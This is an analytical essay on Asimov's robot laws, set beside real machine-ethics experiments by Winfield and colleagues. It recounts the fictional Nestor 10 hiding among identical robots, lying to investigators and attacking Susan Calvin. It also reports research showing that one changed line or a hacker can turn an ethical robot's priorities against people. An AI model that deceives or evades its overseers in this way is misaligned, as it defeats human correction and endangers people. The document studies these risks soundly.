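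*The Robots of Dawn* opens with a much milder case, this time a conflict between two orders under the Second Law. Baley is in the fields outside his city when a police messenger robot, R. Geronimo, tells him headquarters wants him. He says it is his day off. The robot's hands tremble slightly and it repeats the message. Baley sharply orders it to go back. It turns away, turns round again and stops, its whole body vibrating. Ordinary people in the novel call this "roblock", short for robot-block. Geronimo's original order is the stronger, "but not by much", and the robot manages to continue its message in a slurred voice.

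Baley is tempted to strengthen his own order and make the roblock more complete, but he decides against it because the repairs might cost him a year's pay. When he withdraws the order, Geronimo's voice clears at once.

Baley can free Geronimo by taking back an order, but nobody could have released Herbie that way, because Lanning and Bogert can't stop minding that a machine is cleverer than they are, even when they sincerely try. Geronimo also seizes up without an exact tie. If one order has a strength of 10 and the other 9, the robot should simply follow the first, yet it can barely speak. A rule for breaking exact ties would not have helped it. Strain in this kind of brain seems to depend on how strong the opposing pulls are and how nearly they balance.

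### The destruction of Jander Panell

In the main plot, a roblock that nobody can reverse has shut down Jander Panell, a robot on the planet Aurora who looks as human as Daneel. Fandom's *The Robots of Dawn*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, says that Baley calls this "roboticide". The suspect is Jander's inventor, Han Fastolfe, who admits that only he had the skill to do it. His only innocent explanation is an improbable spontaneous fault. According to EBSCO's *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov*, the novel spends some time on why destroying a robot is murder.

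Suspicion falls on Fastolfe because a simple dilemma should no longer break an advanced robot. An earlier kind of robot might have left many suspects, since Baley himself could have damaged the robot Geronimo by raising his voice. But in the novel, an advanced robot that judges two courses of action to be "precisely equal misery-producers" picks one unpredictably and, in the words Clarke quotes, "follows that unquestioningly". This avoids what Asimov calls "mental freeze-out".

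Baley eventually works out that another robot, Giskard Reventlov, shut Jander down. Giskard looks primitive beside Daneel and Jander, but like Herbie he can read minds, an ability he keeps secret. According to Fandom, he used knowledge from Fastolfe's mind to shut Jander down. He wanted to thwart Fastolfe's opponent Amadiro, who had been secretly questioning Jander, and to bring Baley to Aurora. EBSCO's article gives his motive as protecting Jander's creator. In the next novel, Giskard himself breaks down over a law about humanity as a whole.

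### The remedy, step by step

The procedure for advanced robots changes the First Law in four ways:

1. The robot gives every option an amount of harm instead of sorting options into forbidden and permitted.
2. It keeps only the option or options with the least harm.
3. If more than one is left, it picks one at random.
4. It carries out its choice without reopening the question.

The first two steps prevent the paralysis that a flat prohibition causes. Calvin's table had no permitted row, but any finite list of numbers has a smallest one, so the robot always has at least one candidate. If speaking hurts Lanning and Bogert by 3 each and silence hurts them by 4 each, the totals are 6 and 8, so Herbie speaks. If silence also hurts them by 3 each, both totals are 6 and the third step determines his choice.

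Calvin's chant would defeat a robot that had only the first three steps. Whenever Herbie leans towards speaking or staying silent, she reminds him that the choice will hurt. If he made a new random choice after each reminder, he might go back and forth for as long as she kept talking, as a real laboratory robot later wavered between two rescues. The fourth step lets him ignore her, because he has already taken both harms into account.

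A robot should still respond to new facts. If it is swimming towards one of two drowning people and a lifeboat reaches that person first, it should turn to the other. So the robot has to distinguish new facts from repetitions of old ones, and Asimov's "unquestioningly" goes too far if it means that nothing can change the robot's mind.

The quoted passage also does not mention orders. Under a strict ranking of the Laws, a robot facing equal harms would consult the Second Law and then the Third before choosing at random, so a shouted order or the wear on its joints could decide who lives. Choosing at random as soon as the harms tie prevents this.

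Clarke suggests another way out: the robot makes a small arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance in any direction, and then reassesses the situation. That could help a robot whose options depend on its position, but Speedy would drift back to his circle, and Herbie would face the same choice between two harms wherever he stood.

Measuring harm also takes time. Clarke asks whether a robot should act at once to protect somebody or first collect more information, which might reveal a better plan or other people in worse danger. He calls the deadlock that could follow "paralysis by analysis". A robot that waits for exact figures before choosing may stand still for as long as one with no permitted options.

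### Harms with no common scale

Every step depends on the numbers in the first step. Herbie's two harms were at least similar, since both hurt the feelings of the same two men. Clarke asks how a robot should compare a likely but lesser harm to one person with an unlikely but more serious harm to another, and finds Asimov's stories inconsistent on this.

Suppose a robot must choose between a 90% chance of breaking a person's wrist and a 0.1% chance of killing somebody. If a death counts as 1,000 broken wrists, the expected harms are 0.9 and 1, so the robot risks the wrist. If a death counts as 800, they are 0.9 and 0.8, so it risks the life. The facts are the same in both cases, so whoever set the figure for a death made the decision, probably years earlier and without foreseeing this situation.

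A character in one of the stories avoids the problem by counting people. He explains that judging talent, intelligence or usefulness to society would delay a robot until it was "effectively immobilized", and "so we go by numbers". Counting is practical when every harm is a death, but it doesn't help a robot choose between one death and five lost legs, or between harming one person and harming another.

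Sometimes a robot may be unable to rank two harms. Suppose it can prevent either a pianist from losing a finger or a stranger from losing a year's savings, and can't tell which loss is worse. If the losses were equal, adding ten dollars to the stranger's loss would make it the worse of the two. But most people would be as unsure as before, so the losses are hard to compare rather than equal, and a rule for choosing at random between "precisely equal" harms doesn't apply to them. A designer could extend the random choice to every pair of harms that the robot can't rank, but the robot would then decide many serious matters at random.

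### Choosing between people at random

Clarke compares Speedy's circle to the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Choosing at random would solve the donkey's problem, since either bale will do. If a robot can reach only one of two drowning people, choosing at random lets it act, but the other person still drowns.

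There is still a good argument for the coin, which gives each person the same chance and keeps irrelevant facts, such as who owns the robot, from affecting the outcome. Asimov's robots aren't always this impartial. Random choice fits one passage Clarke quotes, in which a robot may not harm a human whether "variety skunk or variety angel", but not another, in which a robot tells somebody that it must put his safety before another person's.

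But the robot gives people an equal chance only when the harms are exactly tied. If it has a 51% chance of saving one swimmer and a 50% chance of saving the other, the harms differ slightly and it always goes to the first. The second has no chance of being chosen, even though the robot may have estimated the one-point difference badly.

A weighted draw would give the weaker case some chance, but it would save fewer people on average. Suppose the robot would save the first swimmer 90% of the time if it tried, and the second 30% of the time. If it always goes to the first, it saves 0.9 people on average. If it draws lots with odds of three to one in favor of the first, it saves 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is 0.15 fewer per emergency. The First Law doesn't settle whether giving the second swimmer a one-in-four chance of being chosen justifies that loss, because it covers harm but not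 fairness.

Random choice also makes robots harder to control. Clarke lists the ability to make arbitrary decisions as one reason people who hand control to a robot may be unable to take it back. People can look for the mistake in an ordinary decision they disagree with, but not in a random one.

### Making the conflict on purpose

*The Robots of Dawn* claims that there is always some way to set up a contradiction, however intricate the brain, and calls this "a fundamental truth of mathematics". It isn't true of the four steps as written, because a finite list has a minimum and a random draw ends. It may be true of a brain like Geronimo's, in which opposing potentials can halt the whole machine, and the plot depends on Jander's brain still working that way underneath. Asimov's remedy seems to be a layer over the old mechanism that stops an ordinary dilemma but not a mind reader with Fastolfe's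 knowledge.

Even a remedy that worked perfectly would leave robots open to blackmail. Clarke imagines a person who threatens to kill himself unless a robot harms somebody else. A robot forbidden to cause or allow any harm has no permitted option if it believes the threat, so it freezes and the blackmailer gains nothing. A robot that minimises harm would carry out the attack if it rated the attack as 10 units of harm and the suicide as 100. In the later novels, harm by action generally counts for more than harm by inaction, but in this example that protects the victim only if harm by action counts for more than ten times as much.

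The robot might overpower the blackmailer or doubt his threat. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that he means it, the expected harm of refusing falls to 5 and it refuses. A robot like Herbie couldn't doubt a blackmailer who meant his threat, because Herbie would know. The robot's best reason to refuse might be that giving in would show other people that the threat works. That harm lies in the future, like Calvin's humiliation, so a robot that compared only immediate harms would miss it.

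## Winfield's experiment: a real robot that could not choose whom to save

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) described a small wheeled robot that they called A, after Asimov, and programmed to keep other robots from driving into a hole. The other robots stood in for people. A succeeded every time it had one robot to save, but when it had to choose between two, it often saved neither, although it had time to reach one.

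Alan Winfield is a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could predict that somebody was about to get hurt and act to prevent it. They were not proposing to build robots that obey the Three Laws, and they wrote that nobody had seriously proposed it.

### Simulating first, then choosing

Winfield and his colleagues began with a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible moves. It simulates each one and scores the danger to itself and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A low-speed collision scores 4.

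| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot then chooses by a short rule:

1. Check whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does.
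2. If so, pick from the moves that are safe for the robot.
3. If not, pick the move, or moves, with the least danger to the person.

In the table, the person's safety depends on the robot, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. Winfield and his colleagues thought this matched the First Law remarkably well, including the inaction clause. The robot's self-protection resembles the Third Law. Nobody gives the robot orders, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the Second Law.

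A prohibition reading would rule out the bump, as it would have ruled out Robbie's rescue of Gloria. The rule is close to strict ranking, since the robot's own safety matters only when the person's safety is not at stake. But if two moves leave the person equally well off and one wrecks the robot, the third step allows both.

Adding the scores with equal weights also favours ahead right, since the four moves total 10, 20, 8 and 10. In a talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) described that move both as the least unsafe for the person and as having the lowest combined score. Both descriptions would not fit the same move if the collision were worse for the robot. If the robot's danger score rose from 4 to 7, the total for ahead right would be 11, and a robot that added the scores would stand still and let the person fall.

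The real robot was an e-puck, a small machine built for teaching. Its simulator, which the team called a consequence engine, ran on a laptop connected to it over WiFi. The laptop started a new round of decisions from scratch every half second. In that time it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, and each prediction looked 10 seconds ahead, so A could compare about 30 moves.

The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A tracking system gave robot A the positions of the other robots, which could not detect the hole.

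Because there were 30 moves to score, the team used potentials instead of a table. One potential pulled A towards its destination. A second, stronger one pulled it towards any robot in danger, and dropped to zero when none was. Khatib had used the same imaginary forces to steer an industrial arm.

### The three trials

In the first trial A was alone, and the straight line to its destination ran through the hole. A steered round the hole every time.

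The second trial added a robot called H, which stood in for a person and drove straight toward the hole. Robot A set off for its destination as before, but changed course when its simulation showed H falling in. It drove close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which made H swerve away, and then continued to its destination. This kept H out of the hole in every run, though a person looking at a phone might not swerve as reliably.

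Winfield recalled that by this point the team had started writing the paper and felt it needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". For the third trial they added a second proxy, H2. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, both pointing at it.

| Proxies saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |
| Total | 33 |

The team had designed the set-up to favour neither proxy, and they put A's successes down to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes showed one proxy in danger half a second before the other. A went to that one first, and if it got there quickly it occasionally had time to save the second.

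### Why A wavered

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Winfield (2014) wrote that A "sometimes dithers". Videos of the failures showed it detecting one proxy and starting towards it, then detecting the other and turning, which lost so much time that it saved neither.

Suppose the proxies will reach the hole in 5 seconds, and A needs 3 seconds to head off either one but loses 1 second each time it switches targets. If it never switches, it saves one proxy with 2 seconds to spare. If it switches twice, it needs all 5 seconds and can still save one. If it switches three times, it needs 6 seconds and loses both.

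Only the last change looks like a mistake. While A still has time to reach either proxy, carrying on and turning round lead to the same predicted result, in which one proxy is saved and one is lost. By the third change, carrying on would save one proxy and turning round would save none. A perfect simulation would have kept A on course at that point, but the real one was rougher. It assumed that the proxies would travel in straight lines, and its second potential rewarded A for heading towards a robot in danger. That reward may have been too strong once A no longer had time to get there.

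Unlike the pulls that held Speedy in his circle, A's two pulls never settled into a balance, because small errors tipped them one way and then the other. A could choose again every half second, whereas Asimov's advanced robots, as a reader of Winfield's blog commented, settle such a tie at random and stick to the result.

A could do this because it had no record of what it had just decided. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, slides for a workshop in Vienna, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) called the robot "in effect, memoryless". They considered the obvious fix, making the robot remember its first decision and keep to it, "just as bad", a move "from indecision to uni-decision".

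The slides don't explain the fault, which is probably that such a robot ignores new facts. If H turned away from the hole, A would keep chasing H while H2 fell in.

A slight preference for the current course would avoid both faults. For example, A could change target only if the other proxy's danger is at least 2 points higher on the 10-point scale. If both proxies were in equal danger, A would keep heading for H. If H turned away and its danger dropped from 10 to 0, A could go to H2. The robot would need to remember only which proxy it is heading for, and someone would have to choose the 2-point threshold.

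The team could also have given A a tie-break rule. They wrote that they decided against it because such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. Winfield added that they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. That is a fair reason in a laboratory but a weaker principle for real machines, because leaving out the rule also affects the outcome. Over the 33 runs, A met 66 proxies and saved 22. Winfield said there was clearly time to rescue one in the runs where A saved neither, so almost any rule that A stuck to, such as "always go left" or a single coin toss, would have saved about 33.

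The team also did not claim that A was ethical in a sense that a philosopher would accept. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues quoted a moral philosopher who thought that any plausible moral theory has to pay some attention to consequences, and that A could therefore attend to "one kind of moral consideration". This is a much weaker claim than saying that A could choose the right action.

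### Checking every case

Thirty-three runs can only sample what a robot might do. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield tried model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). In this method, a computer checks whether a given statement holds in every possible run of a program.

They first rewrote A's decision component in a small language of their own. The component takes a priority list that puts people ahead of robots. It keeps only the moves that do the least total harm to people, and from those, the ones that do the least harm to robots. The robot then picks whichever remaining move takes it nearest its destination. This strict ranking closes the gap in the printed rule. The 2014 code had instead used a weighted sum, with weights the team had chosen to give the same order of priorities.

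The physical arena has too many possible states to check one by one, so the researchers replaced it with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step. Two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

Using a model checker, Dennis and her colleagues confirmed that the robot always reached its destination. They could not confirm that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove that if the robot believed that either of the two people was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in.

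It is odd that it held for both, since two people in danger at once should have forced the robot to abandon one. The robot never faced that choice because of an accident of the layout. It always began by moving to the same far corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. The first person therefore never fell in, and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. The proof is sound, but the model never contained the dilemma that had defeated A. It also could not have shown any dithering, because a robot that crosses the whole grid in one step has no time to change course.

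They then tested the decision component without a surrounding environment. They gave it four abstract moves, each able to lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, a robot in the hole, a person in a collision or a robot in a collision. The model checker explored all 65,536 possibilities, 16 for each move combined across the four moves. It confirmed that the component selects a move that puts a person in the hole only if every other move does too.

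A more awkward result is that the robot will destroy itself to avoid bumping into somebody. The component selects a move that puts the robot in the hole only if every other move would put the robot or a person in the hole, or involve a person in a collision. Dennis and her colleagues listed this among the limits of their language, which could not express that a very bad outcome for the robot might outweigh a mild one for a person. Their example was a robot that comes "too close" to somebody to escape destruction. Allowing that would mean going back to weights, or at least using a cut-off below which harm to people does not count.

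The language had other limits. Somebody had to supply the priorities, and the language rated an outcome as equally bad in every context. That would be a problem for a robot in a home, where privacy and the duty to report may conflict. The language also evaluated only one action ahead, so it could not stop a robot from taking a harmless step into a position where every next step was harmful.

### A humanoid with all three laws

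Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later added the missing Second Law in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). They used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with one again standing in for a person. The arena had two destinations, one of them dangerous, and the stand-in could order the other robot aloud to go to either.

The robot gave each possible move a single score. It first predicted how safe the person would be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that figure was 0.75 or less, it became the score. If it was higher, the robot scored the move only on its own safety and on whether it was obeying an order. Vanderelst and Winfield used settings under which a person counted as safe at about 36 centimetres from the danger. They said that they had chosen the settings arbitrarily and that other values gave similar behaviour.

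They ran four experiments with the same code:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own destination was dangerous, and nobody gave an order | Went to the safe one |
| The proxy ordered it to the dangerous destination | Obeyed |
| The proxy walked towards danger | Headed the proxy off, going closer to the danger itself |
| The proxy walked towards danger after ordering the robot elsewhere | Headed the proxy off, then carried out the order |

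In the second experiment, whether the robot obeyed changed the score by more than its own safety ever could, so the sum gave the same result as a strict ranking of the laws.

The humanoid's software also had a margin to stop it switching needlessly between moves. It imposed the best move only if that move beat the next best by at least 0.2. None of the four experiments had two people to rescue. If two rescues were equally good, this rule, taken literally, would impose neither, and the robot would carry on to wherever it was going. To avoid this, the margin has to compare a new move with the current one, not the best move with the next best.

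In a later demonstration, Vanderelst put a humanoid robot in front of two proxies for humans. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield captioned the video "our indecisive robot can save them both". A robot's wavering does no harm if it has enough time to save both.

### Changing one line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) then explored what else the same machinery could do. They built a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball, using two buttons on the floor instead of cups. The robot knew which button was correct, but the "person", again a NAO, did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one. It predicted where each choice would leave them both and gave each result a value. The "person" always went to whichever button the robot pointed at.

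One line of the program combined the values for the person and the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line.

| What the line counted | If the person headed for the correct button | If the person headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The person's result | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct one |
| The robot's own result | Went there itself and blocked the way | Went to the correct one and let the person lose |
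| Minus the person's result | Pointed to the wrong one | Did nothing |

They called the three robots ethical, competitive and aggressive. The aggressive one used the same prediction of what the person would do, and the same knowledge of what the person wanted, to make the person lose, even though it gained nothing by doing so.

This goes further than any of the six orders in Munroe's cartoon, because a minus sign can make a robot count harm as a gain, and no order of the Three Laws does that. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that a mistake in the earlier humanoid's code, even a typo that leaves the program valid, could completely reverse its priorities.

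Vanderelst and Winfield first concluded that engineering alone could not prevent misuse and that ethical robots needed laws and regulation around them. In the conference version of the paper, published under the same title (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), they now had "serious doubts" about building ethical decisions into robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. A dishonest manufacturer could hide a bias in the rules, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could reverse the rules in a whole fleet. They thought encryption or a check with a secure server would not stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

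The experiment alone does not make the case against ethical robots, and Vanderelst and Winfield called its result hardly surprising. The case rests on their further claim, which they did not test, that ethical robots are easier to turn into weapons than other robots because a few rules govern so much of their behaviour. A driverless car with no explicit ethics also has to predict where pedestrians are going, and its software scores hitting one as a bad outcome, so an attacker might be able to reverse the sign of that score too.

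Spreading the rules out would also make them harder to check. Dennis and her colleagues could check the decision component in isolation because it was small and separate from the rest of the robot, but those features also make its priorities easy to reverse. A model check would catch a typing error that reversed them before the robot left the factory, because the component would fail the first proof. It would not help if somebody changed the code afterwards.

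### The laws as a test code

By then Asimov's laws had a modest role as an example for trying out methods. Vanderelst and Winfield had used them because, unlike general theories such as utilitarianism, they are about robots and how robots treat people. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer above the robot's ordinary controls. Dennis and Fisher (2024) wrote in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that they had treated the laws in that work as "a test code of ethics", despite the laws' obvious shortcomings.

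In the test, a person moves among safe and dangerous objects. If the robot predicts that the person is heading for a dangerous one, a planner suggests points where the robot could step in, and a program compares the suggestions using the three laws. Model checking showed that the robot chose a plan that broke the Third Law only when every other plan broke the First or the Second. Dennis and Fisher noted that the program followed the ranking of the laws correctly, but that they had not checked whether the ranking matched what the people affected would want.

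They illustrated the difference with a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. The home followed the principle of double effect, an old rule in Catholic moral theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. In the example, a fire breaks out at night and the occupants need the lights on to see their way out. The designers had given the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Turning on the lights therefore counted as using a bad effect as the means to a good one, so the home ruled out the evacuation.

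The home didn't break any of its rules, and Dennis and Fisher thought that many people would have approved the model without spotting the problem. They had tried to verify that the home always chose to evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day. They propose testing plain cases like this one as a way to deal with dilemmas on which nobody agrees. A similar check for A might test whether it always saves at least one proxy when it has time to save either, and any of the 14 failed runs would have shown that it doesn't.

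### Work since 2025

In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that there were still no ethical robots in the real world and that none seemed likely for some years. On Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), he discussed his work on standards for the people who build robots. He considers the ethics of roboticists more urgent than the ethics of robots.

A few researchers have continued this work. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a way to check ethical decisions based on risk, and presents it as a follow-up to Dennis and her colleagues' model checking. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) builds a consequence engine into the controller of a robot arm. It combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic check because, it argues, purely rule-based designs adapt poorly to changing surroundings. The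 learned estimate replaces the scores that Winfield and his colleagues set by hand, such as 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. It may suit more situations, but it is harder to inspect than their four-row table.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) addresses A's problem most directly. It criticises consequence engines for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes judging a machine's whole course of behaviour by keeping a running total of its deviations, which it calls "mechanical guilt". A's dithering was a fault in its whole course of behaviour, since each half-second choice was defensible. But a running total would have caught it only if someone had counted abandoning a rescue as a deviation.

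## "Little Lost Robot": the First Law without its second half

Winfield's robot A could treat every danger as a reason to act, because its arena had one hole and nobody had a reason to go near it. The people in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) walk into danger as part of their job. They are developing an interstellar drive at Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, and some of the work exposes them to gamma rays. A man can safely spend half an hour in the weaker fields. There have been only two accidents, neither fatal.

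Gamma rays destroy a positronic brain much sooner than they harm a person. Whenever a man stepped into a gamma field, the nearest robot ran in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and nobody could work until all the robots had left the area. If it was a little stronger, the robot collapsed on the way and the base lost an expensive machine.

General Kallner, who heads the project, tells Susan Calvin that his staff tried arguing with the robots. The robots replied that a man who could safely stay in the fields for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. The staff told the robots that they were risking their own lives on a remote chance, and gave them strict orders to keep out of the fields whatever happened. Neither worked, because the First Law takes priority over both obedience (the Second Law) and self-preservation (the Third).

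The robots always put the First Law ahead of the Second, however small the risk to a human. Even if the chance that a technician forgets the time and dies is only 1 in 100,000, they go in, and no order is forceful enough to stop them.

The government asked U. S. Robots for a few robots of the NS-2 model, known as Nestors, with a shorter First Law: "No robot may harm a human being." Without the inaction clause, these robots could leave the technicians alone. Both sides kept the change secret, because the government's only defence against opponents of robots was that every robot had an unbreakable First Law. Nobody told Calvin, the company's head psychologist.

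Kallner's version of the law is almost the same as the mock commandment in Clough's poem that had prompted Asimov to add the clause. Clough was ridiculing people who think they have done their duty if they haven't killed anyone. But his word "officiously" also describes the robots at Hyper Base rather well, and Kallner had a real problem with them.

### A killing in two permitted steps

Peter Bogert, the mathematician from "Liar!", challenges Calvin to name one way in which a modified robot could harm somebody. She describes a robot holding a heavy weight above a man:

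1. The robot lets go. It knows that it is strong and quick enough to catch the weight in time, so it expects no harm and the law allows this.
2. The weight falls. Gravity is now doing the work, and the robot changes its mind about catching it. It is only failing to act, and the law allows that too.

An ordinary robot could also drop the weight, but the inaction clause would then make the robot catch it. Bogert calls the example "an awful stretch of imagination". The problem is less far-fetched for a robot in the middle of a job. A robot bus driver with the shorter law could set off safely and then stop steering.

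The robot has to change its mind between the steps. If it planned from the start to let the weight fall, then letting go would be part of a plan to kill, and a law that applied to whole plans would forbid it. That law would not stop a robot that decided to kill only after letting go.

The engineers could have made a smaller change by keeping the inaction clause only for dangers the robot itself had created. The robot would then have to catch any weight it dropped and keep steering any bus it drove, but it wouldn't have to drag technicians out of gamma fields, since it didn't put them there. It would still be allowed to let a stranger drown if it hadn't caused the danger.

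### Sixty-three robots

The modified robots cause no serious trouble for months. Then Gerald Black, a young physicist who is behind with his work, loses his temper with one called Nestor 10, swears at it and tells it to "Go lose yourself." The robot obeys by hiding among sixty-two ordinary NS-2 robots on a cargo ship that is about to leave. The company had left serial numbers off the whole model to disguise the modified ones, so nobody can tell which robot is Nestor 10.

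Calvin interviews all sixty-three robots and orders each to tell the truth. All of them deny having worked at the base. Bogert explains that nobody can cancel Black's order, because Black had the most authority over the missing robot and spoke with the greatest possible urgency. Calvin would rather destroy all the robots, at 30,000 dollars each, but Bogert refuses, so she sets up tests.

In the first test, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. Calvin and Bogert expect the sixty-two ordinary robots to jump forward, because the First Law requires it. They hope that Nestor 10, who has a choice, will be slower. Over ten trials all sixty-three jump, and their timings look alike. Removing the clause left Nestor 10 free to rescue a human but not obliged to, so the test cannot distinguish it from the others when it chooses to jump.

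Calvin designs the second test to leave Nestor 10 no choice. She tells the robots that the electric cables between them and the man will kill any robot that touches them, although a relay will cut the current. She reasons that ordinary robots will run at the cables anyway, but that the Third Law will keep Nestor 10 in his seat because he has no duty to rescue the man and no orders. When the weight falls, none of the sixty-three robots moves.

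Calvin questions them one by one. The twenty-eighth robot says that the risk of its own destruction would not have stopped it. But if it died on the way, the weight would crush the man anyway, and someone it might have saved later could come to harm. Another robot had suggested this reasoning the night before, but it can't say which one.

Before the third test, Calvin keeps the robots from talking to one another. Bogert tells each robot that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, that they would destroy it instantly, and that it may as well stay where it is. Calvin herself sits in the chair as the person in danger. The rays are really infrared, which is harmless. Ordinary Nestors can detect radiation but cannot identify the type, but Nestor 10 recognises the infrared because the staff at Hyper Base have taught him physics. He sees that the way is safe, assumes that the others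 will run, and takes two steps before he realises that no other robot has moved.

This test detects what Nestor 10 had learned at the base and his wish to behave like the others. It doesn't detect the missing clause.

Once Calvin has identified the lost robot, he comes towards her, insisting that nobody must find him, and his arm forces her to the ground. Black floods the room with gamma rays for five seconds, which destroys the robot without hurting her. Kallner agrees to destroy the other modified Nestors and to use ordinary robots or none.

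Nestor 10 never drops a weight on anyone, and Calvin attributes his attack to resentment instead. She says that every robot resents taking orders from weaker beings and that only the First Law holds the resentment down. Her claim is about Asimov's imaginary brains and gives no reason to expect resentment in a real machine. Her example of the falling weight doesn't depend on resentment, because the gap is in the wording of the law.

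### Why the ordinary robots stayed seated

Robots had rushed into gamma fields to rescue people, yet they sat still while a weight fell on a man. A strict ranking of the Laws accounts for both. Entering a gamma field might remove a small risk to a technician, so the First Law favoured it. In the cable test, the man would die whether or not the robot moved, so the First Law favoured neither option. Nobody had given an order, so the robot stayed still to protect itself, as the Third Law required. Clarke credits this outcome to the robots' skill in analysing a decision, not to the Laws themselves.

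The jumping in the first test also fits. After a few trials the robots must have known that the beam would stop the weight, but if they allowed for even a tiny chance that the beam would miss, jumping was still the better option, and it did them no harm.

The robot's other argument, about people it might save later, goes further because it brings the robot's own survival under the First Law. Suppose a robot expects to save 0.01 lives over the rest of its career, or one life for every hundred robots. It should then run at the cables only if it has more than a 1% chance of reaching the man. In a gamma field where the technician has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, even a certain rescue saves only 0.00001 lives, a thousandth of what the robot could have saved later. A robot that reasoned this way would not have sacrificed itself at Hyper Base to begin with.

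The engineers might not have needed to change the First Law to stop losing robots. According to Kallner, they had argued to the robots that the man was safe and that the risk was not worth taking. He doesn't mention telling them that they would collapse before they reached the man. Bogert tells the robots this in a short interview, and all sixty-two ordinary ones stay seated through the third test, even though their First Law is intact.

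The same briefing would not stop robots from interfering in weaker fields, where they could survive long enough to pull a man out. To let the men work, the robots would need to ignore small risks or follow a rule like Tom Sorell's, which lets a competent adult accept some danger.

Nestor 10's argument was sound, which makes the robots' answers hard to use as evidence. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, suggested in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence is to ask it to justify its decisions. Calvin heard the same justification from all sixty-three robots, but one of them had no duty to save anybody and was repeating the argument to stay hidden.

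### What the other laws now allow

The Second and Third Laws each contain an exception that refers to the First, so shortening the First Law also narrowed both exceptions without changing their wording.

| Situation | Full First Law | Without the inaction clause |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is in danger and the robot can help safely | Must help | May help or not |
| Helping would save the person but destroy the robot | Must help | Must not, under the Third Law |
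| The same, but somebody orders the robot to help | Must help | Must help, under the Second Law |
| Somebody orders the robot not to help | Must help anyway | Must obey |
| The robot has dropped a weight and can still catch it | Must catch it | May let it fall |

In the second and fourth rows, Kallner's robots have to stand by. The Third Law now forbids any rescue that would destroy the robot, and a murderer who finds a robot near his victim can stop it from intervening by telling it to stay out of the way. Kallner says only that the robots have no compulsion to prevent harm from something like gamma rays, which suggests that they are free to choose.

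People also lose a means of controlling the robot, because danger to a human no longer compels it to act. If Speedy had been a modified Nestor, Powell could not have broken the deadlock by walking into the sunlight, and would have had to hope that his cry for help counted as an order. Calvin has the same difficulty with Nestor 10, whereas she could have drawn an ordinary robot out of hiding by convincing it that somebody would suffer unless it came forward.

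Clarke concludes from the story that implementing only part of a law is risky, and that people would need ways to audit robots for such changes. Calvin's tests are an audit of this kind, and the first two fail because the robot she is looking for knows their purpose.

### Interference without limit

Keeping the clause also causes problems well beyond Hyper Base. Moor pointed out that robots wanted as servants might have to roam the world preventing harm. A robot personal assistant might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), an earlier version of the article, he wrote that such results are likely if robots follow the laws literally.

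If the Laws are strictly ranked, the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction also affects robots that are busy following orders. Somebody is always in danger somewhere, so if an owner asks for tea and the robot could reduce that danger by leaving the house, the First Law requires it to leave. Asimov's robots stay at home, perhaps because a danger they can't see sets up very little potential in their brains. That keeps them useful, but it also means that whether they must save somebody depends on whether they happen to see the danger.

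The clause also means that a robot can never be fully off duty. Clarke discusses a robot told to do nothing until it hears its name. If it suspends most of its functions, an attacker could disable a robot guard just by telling it to wait. If it keeps watching for people in danger, it isn't really waiting. He also notes that the First Law might make a robot protect an attacker by restraining the person defending himself.

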